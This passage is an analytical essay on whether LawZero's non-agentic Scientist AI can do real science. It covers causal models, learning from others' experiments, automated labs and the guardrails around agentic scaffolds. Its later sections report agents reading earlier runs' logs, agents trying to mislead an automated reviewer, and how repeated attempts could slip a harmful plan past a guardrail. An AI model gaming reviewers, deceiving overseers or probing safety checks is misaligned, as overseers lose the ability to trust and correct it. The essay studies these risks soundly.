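Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of causation, sorts such questions into three levels. The lowest is about seeing, such as how many of the hives without mites are weak. The middle one is about doing, such as how many would be weak if the beekeeper kept mites out. The highest is about imagining, such as whether a particular dead colony would have survived if she had treated it. In symbols, the first two questions ask for

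P(weak | no mites) and P(weak | do(no mites))

The first probability is 20% under both theories, while the second is 20% under A and 50% under B. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that knowing the answer to every question on the lowest level is almost never enough to answer every question on the middle level.

The LessWrong post is mistaken about the design when it says that Bengio's plan can't leave the lowest level, even with more data, because it relies on conditional probabilities. The theories that Bengio and colleagues average over are causal models, in which each variable has an equation for how it depends on its causes. To predict the effect of keeping mites out, one replaces the equation for mites with "no mites" and recalculates everything that depends on mites. If A and B are equally likely, an accurate Predictor would predict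 that 35% of the protected hives will become weak, halfway between 20% and 50%. For hives that merely happen to have no mites, it would still predict 20%.

A system can represent the effects of an action without being able to take it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of AI systems that simulate their surroundings, points out that a weather emulator can work without containing a planner.

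However, the post is right that the answer of 35% is wrong whichever theory is true, and that the Predictor can't improve it from the beekeeper's table. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept this in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, where they explain that the system has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

The beekeeper does have that drive, and the Scientist AI could advise her. Inspecting one more ordinary hive has an expected information gain of zero, while keeping mites out of one hive has an expected gain of about 0.07 bits, so choosing by expected information gain leads to the experiment that the objection requires. Someone has to carry it out, but that doesn't have to be the Predictor.

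### How far assumptions can go

The post concedes that assumptions about causes can partly replace experiments. A commenter suggested assuming that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. Bengio and colleagues build in the first assumption by restricting their causal models to ones consistent with the order of events.

If the beekeeper's records showed that mites usually arrived several weeks before a colony weakened, that would be evidence against theory B. It would not establish theory A, because a damp site might attract mites in spring and weaken the bees in summer. The reply in the comments was that time order is "not going to help you solve much", and that a system relying on people's causal language would be an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist. That seems too harsh on such a system. An index that combined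 thousands of causal claims and weighed each one against the measurements would find some contradictions and gaps that no reader had noticed. But it could not settle a causal question on which people had no evidence.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by requiring that, as the dataset grows, what it reveals about the true causal structure approach everything that observable facts could reveal. They allow for harmless ambiguities, such as whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way round. But the requirement is an assumption about how people collect data, and training can't make it true. If every beekeeper only inspects hives, the dataset can grow forever without meeting the requirement, and the Predictor's answer will stay at 35%.

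### A theorem about robust systems

Richens and Everitt also prove a theorem that critics could easily read as support for their view. It concerns regret, which is how far a system's choices fall short of the best possible ones. If a system keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. When regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to the regret, and a system with no regret must have the right model.

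In the beekeeper's problem, for example, suppose a program forecasts weak hives from mite counts in two valleys. In the first, nobody treats hives, so the right forecast for a hive without mites is 20%. In the second, every keeper keeps mites out, so the right forecast is 20% if theory A is true and 50% if theory B is true. A program that forecasts correctly in both valleys has in effect learned which theory is true, and an observer could learn this from its forecasts.

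Although the paper is about "agents", its theorem applies however the system was trained. It covers only tasks in which the system's choices don't affect its environment, such as classification and forecasting. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to tasks where they do, but they haven't proved this. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens, so she has to know beforehand how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The theorem implies that a good Predictor, like the doctor, needs a causal model, but not that it must have acted to get one.

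It does set a limit on what LawZero can build. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, no training method will produce a system that copes with every change. Richens and Everitt apply this to the kind of case in the beekeeper's table, where figures from a single unchanged environment don't determine the causal structure without further assumptions.

Data from a changed environment can be enough, though, even if the system didn't make the change. Suppose the keepers in a third valley feed their colonies so well that none is weak. If mites turn up in only 20% of the hives there, rather than in half as they do elsewhere, then weakness was letting them in; if they still turn up in half, it wasn't. A Predictor could learn this from a count of mites in that valley, without feeding the bees itself. Such changes happen often, as when a government bans a chemical or a hospital runs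 out of a drug, and they leave records.

A system that has to be robust to fewer changes needs less causal knowledge, so a system can be very useful even if it has little. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which, according to research they cite, has not improved anyone's understanding of the underlying chemistry. A laboratory that judged a Predictor only by its accuracy under familiar conditions could therefore wrongly conclude that the Predictor had learned a causal model.

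### Learning from other people's experiments

The causal objection is strongest against a system that learns only from observations. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI's dataset to also include medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." A drug trial, for example, provides causal evidence even to a reader who didn't run it.

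Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn to experiment by studying records of somebody else's experiments. They built puzzles with five variables, A to E, whose causal links differed each time. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others changed, then chose the change that would raise a target variable the most. The AI learned only by imitating recordings of this program. D never influenced E, even indirectly, in the recorded puzzles.

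In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E, and the AI now had to run its own experiments. It discovered this unfamiliar link and used it, scoring close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched shortcuts such as repeating whatever had worked best so far or following correlations. Another version had ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered. The AI learned to experiment only on the marked variables, even in combinations it had never seen in training.

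The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In its puzzles, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties, which the model wasn't told, determined the correct object. The model saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, then faced a puzzle where the answer was the third. It could find the answer by choosing its own experiments, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

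Lampinen and colleagues quote Pearl's argument that a system stays on the lowest level of his causal hierarchy as long as it works only on observed data, without reference to the world outside those data. An explanation in ordinary language, such as "the hives died because of the mites", could supply that reference. Scientific papers are full of such explanations, though a Scientist AI would have to judge how far to trust each one.

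These experiments are the best evidence that a system can learn how to experiment without practising. When tested, however, the AI had to intervene rather than just watch. In a laboratory that used a Scientist AI, people would intervene for it, and the experiments give no reason to think this would fail. But the AI learned by imitating a program with a goal, which LawZero doesn't want its Predictor to do. The puzzles were also far simpler than a cell. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems trained partly by acting will generally learn more robust strategies than passive ones, and studies of people and animals suggest the same. These experiments suggest that a passive learner can also learn such strategies, but it will probably need more data.

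### Trying things and keeping what works

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argues that discovery consists of trying new possibilities (variation), finding out which are good (evaluation) and keeping those (selective retention), The Decoder reported in 2026. In his view, supervised learning, in which a network fits answers supplied by someone else, can't do this because it has no way to find out whether a new idea is good. A standard network also gets most of its variation from its random starting settings, and it can lose the ability to learn as its structure becomes rigid. Sutton wants an AI that manages the whole process by itself over long periods.

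Sutton's view has been consistent. In *The future of AI*, he predicts that learning from experience will be much more powerful than learning from human data, because a system can keep gaining new knowledge from experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host summarised his complaint about language models as being that they can't learn on the job and that making them bigger won't fix this.

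A Scientist AI would do more of this than Sutton's description of supervised learning suggests. Biologists calculate how selection changes the share of each type in a population with the formula

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes' rule has the same form, with a theory's probability in place of the share and its likelihood in place of the fitness. Updating a posterior is therefore a kind of selection among theories, and the Explainer would supply the variation. Both the variation and the selection could happen inside a computer, without a laboratory.

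Fitness here depends on data people have already collected. A Scientist AI could find that a new theory of ageing fits every published measurement better than the old one, but it couldn't find out what happens in an experiment nobody has run. Sutton is right that finding this out takes contact with the world. The research cycle provides that contact, with variation, evaluation and retention spread across a computer, a laboratory and a series of training runs.

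Spacing out the training runs makes the system slow to retain new results, because Bengio and colleagues let those results change the network only in a later run. If a run takes three months, a new result can't change the network for about that long. Starting each run from a fresh network would avoid the rigidity that Sutton describes, but LawZero would have to repeat the full training every time.

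A quicker route is for a laboratory to put Monday's result into the context of Tuesday's question. Bengio and colleagues allow information from tools to enter this way, as well as new documents once the contextualization step has labelled them. The Scaffold would have to store the results and supply them each time. The AI in Lampinen and colleagues' puzzles worked similarly. After training, it solved each new puzzle by holding the results of its own experiments in memory. It is a much harder question whether a network can absorb a year of laboratory work this way, rather than five or ten quick trials.

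Sutton could answer that discovery depends on thousands of small trials, most too trivial to record. A chemist who has spoiled a reaction twenty times knows things about it that never reach a dataset. This is a good reason to expect a Scientist AI to miss some of what a working scientist learns. But it could still make the discovery, as long as the chemist still works in the laboratory and reads its answers.

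### The price of removing agency

A Predictor that doesn't act could still be a weaker scientist than an agent that costs the same. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one commenter suggested that more agentic systems probably get more ability from each unit of computation. If so, and if competitors or funders demand a certain level of ability, a developer who removes agency must use more computation to reach it. The extra computation might bring back some of the agency.

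The commenter gave a deliberately silly example of avoiding ordinary training, which was to choose a network's settings at random until some combination fit the data. This would take an absurd amount of computing, and the commenter doubted that anyone would think the result safer. The net effect of a more reasonable method is unknown, and the commenter thought that finding out might take experiments.

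Suppose a Scientist AI needed ten times as much computing as an agent of equal ability, and the computing needed for a given ability halved every year. The Scientist AI would then be about 3.3 years behind. If it needed a hundred times as much, it would be about 6.6 years behind. Laboratories would still get the speedup eventually, but many would have started using agents in the meantime.

Training the Predictor from scratch also means LawZero must pay again for much of what other companies' models have already learned. Because LawZero has far less money than those companies, this cost could easily matter more than the loss of agency.

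There is also evidence that training a model to act can make it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model behave in ways people approve of. These models had become worse at predicting the next word in arbitrary documents, their original task. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs an implicit blueprint to write a long, coherent answer, and that following one narrows the range of continuations it considers, which makes it worse at predicting what other people would write. They think this may remain a basic trade-off even as training methods improve.

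If they are right, a system that only predicts could predict better with the same computation. *Agentic World Modeling* similarly argues that acting well requires exploration, a well-specified reward and search on top of a good model of the world. A developer who doesn't need those could devote all their resources to the model.

However, predicting the next word of someone else's document is very different from predicting the yield of a reaction. A model can get better at predicting yields while getting worse at predicting words, and a chemist would benefit from that trade. The models were also from 2024. Any loss of predictive ability from acting has not stopped newer models that can work as agents, such as GPT-6 Astra in Vivalt's study, from becoming good forecasters.

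*New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026, mostly from a single prompt for each. These results show that a system can make discoveries without acting on the world while it works. But OpenAI may have trained the model with reinforcement learning, and the results don't show whether it could have learned to make discoveries without that training.

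## What is lost if people run the experiments, and what changes if software does?

If the Predictor never acts, someone or something else has to run the experiments it recommends. People can run them, as in the research cycle of 2025. A Scaffold can run searches, simulations or robots, with a Guardrail checking what it does. A laboratory can also use an agentic AI instead of a Scientist AI to run the whole project, from choosing the question to writing up the result. Relying on people is usually the slowest option, but how much slower depends mostly on how long each experiment takes.

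### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a paint company is looking for a paint that doesn't fade. It can test a sample under a strong lamp for an hour, or on a sunny wall for three months. Either way, a person needs a day to approve the next sample and set it up, and software could do this at once. If the test takes time t and the person takes time d, removing the person speeds up each round by a factor of

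(t + d) / t

| Length of test | Round with a person | Round without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 hours | 1 hour | 25 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 1 day | 2 |
| 1 week | 8 days | 7 days | 1.14 |
| 3 months | 92 days | 91 days | 1.01 |

Full automation makes each round of the lamp test 25 times faster, but each round of the wall test only about 1% faster. Amdahl's law applies again, because nobody can speed up the test itself.

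The company can also reduce the delay without removing the person. If she approves 24 lamp tests at a time, they take two days, compared with one day under full automation, so the speedup from automation falls from 25 times to 2. But she has to choose all 24 tests before seeing any results.

Robots also cause delays when they break down. Autonomous laboratories now run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but students still have to deal with the faults (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

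### Two automated laboratories

In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and beat the previous lowest cost after three.

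*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best process and 27% more protein per litre. R&D World puts the new cost at $422 per gram, which implies that the earlier process cost about $700. The protein was a standard test case, so the savings might differ for other proteins. Because the comparison is with an earlier process, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 did better than an ordinary optimiser would have with the same robots.

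The six rounds took six months with minimal human intervention. If a person had taken a day to approve each round, the work would have taken six days longer, or about 3%. Most of the benefit of automation must therefore have come from robots that could handle 6,000 mixtures a round, and very little from keeping people out of the decisions. But a person would have needed 100 hours a round to examine every mixture for one minute, so people could realistically approve the plan for a round and leave the individual checks to code.

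*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google prototype with checks of this kind. Its software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the liquid in each container. Before the robot receives an instruction, the software checks that the arm won't hit anything or try to draw liquid from an empty well. Scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

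These checks protect the equipment, but they don't show whether a result is right. In one search, Google's system wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement. Control samples then showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. A Scaffold could include such controls in every experiment, whether or not the Predictor requested them.

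### ARIA's invented worlds

The protein project had a fixed target, so it didn't test whether an AI can find out how something unfamiliar works. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried to test this directly in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). The study put language models in five simulated worlds whose laws differ from Earth's. The worlds covered physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect, and each had about five hidden rules. The models had up to 24 hours to discover the rules by running experiments.

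The system, called Albert, gives copies of one model different jobs. An Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks the most useful experiment, and a Technician runs it. A Chronicler summarises the record when it grows too long.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In each of the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules. These scores overstate the models' performance, because they come from the best of three attempts and wrong rules weren't penalized. A model that reported three true rules and two false ones scored as well as one that reported only the three true ones, but in a real laboratory somebody would have to find out which two were false. However, scores rose sharply in the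 six months before the test, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

Rowstron and Chadha also asked Albert to design a material by mixing 40 ingredients, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Letting the models write their own programs helped surprisingly little by itself. With this freedom, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some models also wrote optimisers so large that they ran out of time or memory. With a Scaffold, people could set the budget and the search method in advance. This would prevent such waste, but the system couldn't then switch to a better method that nobody had thought of.

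In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of discovering the rules themselves. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to seal off each run to keep the attempts independent. The same behaviour could mislead a laboratory that wanted two independent analyses of an experiment, since the second agent might agree with the first only because it had read the first analysis. A Predictor can't search for files, so it would see only what people or the Scaffold gave it.

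### The case against autonomous AI scientists

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are useful collaborators but can't yet run a natural science project on their own. They don't think larger models or better scaffolding would be enough. They make an exception for mathematics, because computers can check proofs quickly.

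Their first objection is that AI works best on things that are easy to measure, so researchers who use it may neglect other problems. For example, a model can search for a battery material that conducts well, but people have to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. Their second objection is that published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of a laboratory's practical knowledge. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

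The third objection is that training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues looked for this by asking twelve models from four providers to propose hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. For hypotheses about materials, the average similarity was 0.64 between models from different providers and 0.72 between repeated answers from a single model, where 1 means identical in meaning. Ten hypotheses from one model were as varied as about 2.9 completely different ones, and taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. This shows that the models produce similar hypotheses, but it doesn't show that preference training is the reason, since they also learned from much of the same text.

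Bisht and colleagues' last objection is that most tests of scientific AI score single predictions, while real research involves changing one's mind over weeks or months. Two of them also worked on the study in which agents often ignored evidence. They add that in a controlled study by other researchers, people and AI together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

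A Scientist AI would avoid some of these problems. It would have no preference training, and if people used it as an adviser, they would still choose the questions. But it would learn from the same incomplete literature, so it would also lack practical knowledge and knowledge of failed experiments.

Bisht and colleagues' proposed remedy resembles a Scientist AI in several ways. They want AI scientists to keep an explicit record of competing hypotheses throughout a project, update the probability of each after every experiment, and choose the next experiment by expected information gain. But Bengio and colleagues gave the Predictor no memory between questions, because a lasting memory could help it develop hidden goals, so the Scaffold or the researchers would have to keep the record.

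### Putting the agency in the Scaffold

To answer the objection that a useful AI must act, Bengio and colleagues separate the part that acts from the part that has to be honest. The Scaffold's goals are in code that people can read, whereas the goals of an agentic AI trained by reinforcement learning are in billions of learned numbers, where nobody can simply look them up.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow tool use on three conditions. A tool must bring the Predictor's answer to the current question closer to the exact posterior. Its output may enter only as information in the question. Using the tool must not train the Predictor to influence the world.

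Simulations and calculations fit these conditions well. If the paint company asks whether a pigment absorbs ultraviolet light, a physics calculation can bring the Predictor's estimate closer to what its data already imply. A robot that tests the pigment under the lamp produces new data, and so changes the right estimate. The first condition, read strictly, doesn't cover this. Bengio and colleagues clearly intend the system to receive new observations somehow, but they leave the design of a Scientist AI with "full agentic capabilities" to later work.

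They also say that their argument doesn't cover the safety of agentic Scaffolds, the arrangement that could save the most time. Their theorem concerns the danger that the Predictor itself turns out to have harmful aims. It doesn't cover an honest Predictor inside a program that pursues a harmful goal or recklessly pursues a good one.

A person can easily read a program that tells the system to find the cheapest paint that never fades, but can't tell from it which plans the system will find. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system pursuing a goal that is hard to achieve within its safety rules could find loopholes in them. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. It would almost certainly catch a single harmful plan that someone proposed by accident. But if a Scaffold tried up to 5,000 harmful variants, there would be a 99% chance that one would pass, assuming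 the Guardrail's errors were independent. Limiting the number of attempts or having a person read the final plan would reduce this danger, but either would also give up some of the speed.

The danger varies between fields. In a search for better paints by simulation, the Scaffold may need only a calculator and a list of pigments, so even a bad plan could do little harm. Robots that handle viruses are much more dangerous. Many experiments on cells and animals take weeks, so having a person approve them would add little delay. A sensible laboratory could automate the quick, harmless tests and keep people in charge of the slow or dangerous ones. This would preserve most of the speedup, except where tests are both quick and dangerous, as in research on computer attacks.

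### When the best plan is to build an agent

Even without a Scaffold, people could ask a Scientist AI for a plan and follow it. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, argues that this could bring agency back. People who ask for the best way to reach a goal usually want a plan that makes good use of the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. Even a plan that doesn't mention this could have that effect, if it involves consulting the AI so often that people end up carrying out its decisions.

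One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. Another pointed out that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be to build an agent.

A Scientist AI would be fairly safe from this in the ordinary research cycle. If the paint company asks which of 50 samples to put under the lamp, "build an agent" is not a possible answer. The problem comes with broad questions such as "How can we develop a paint that never fades within a year?" Building an agent might be the fastest way to do that, and then an honest answer would recommend it, even if the system had no hidden goal of becoming an agent. The Guardrail might stop an obviously dangerous plan, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a mild recommendation to automate one more step.

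Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is perhaps the most realistic version of the worry for a laboratory. The paint company might first let the software choose the samples, then let it order the pigments, and finally stop reading its reports. Each change would save a little time, and nobody would have to decide to build an agent.

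### What trust is worth

A trustworthy system could save time even if it worked more slowly than an agent, because people would need to do less checking. Suppose an agent finishes a project in one week, but people need ten more to make sure it hasn't hidden a flaw in the work. A team using a Scientist AI takes four weeks on the same project and two more to look for honest mistakes, so it finishes in six weeks instead of 11. If a computer could check either team's work in a minute, the team with the agent would finish about three weeks earlier.

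Bengio and colleagues expect trust to matter most in research on how to build a safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An untrustworthy agent might give advice that served its own aims. For instance, it could propose code with a back door (a way to take control later) that people couldn't detect. A false result about paint would probably be discovered when the paint faded, but a flaw in the design of a superintelligent agent might not show until people could no longer correct it.

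This argument assumes that the Scientist AI can be trusted. LawZero's case for that depends on mathematical assumptions about training and on a contextualization step that nobody has fully designed. Even an honest system could overlook a back door. Researchers would still have to test its advice, though they could worry less that it was trying to deceive them.

### Agents that already do safety research

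Agents have begun to do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared their results.

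In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of these. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers.

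Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test their ideas and improve them, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But making so many attempts is a real advantage of automation. If five agents made 150 attempts in 48 hours, each agent finished one about every 1.6 hours. If each attempt had also waited a day for a person's approval, the same work would have taken 32 days instead of two.

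Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might fail against a more determined agent.

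These results weaken the argument that safety research needs a non-agentic helper, at least for failures that people can measure. Hidden tests and automatic review made the agents useful without anyone having to trust them. No such test exists for whether a superintelligent agent would be safe, and Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But the two kinds of research may not stay separate. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and brought it to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. If AI companies come to rely on one model to train the next, a deceptive model could plant the flaws that Bengio's group fears.

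Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow when failures appear only after days of work, because agents will no longer be able to try hundreds of methods quickly. They suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. A Scientist AI could make those predictions without acting.
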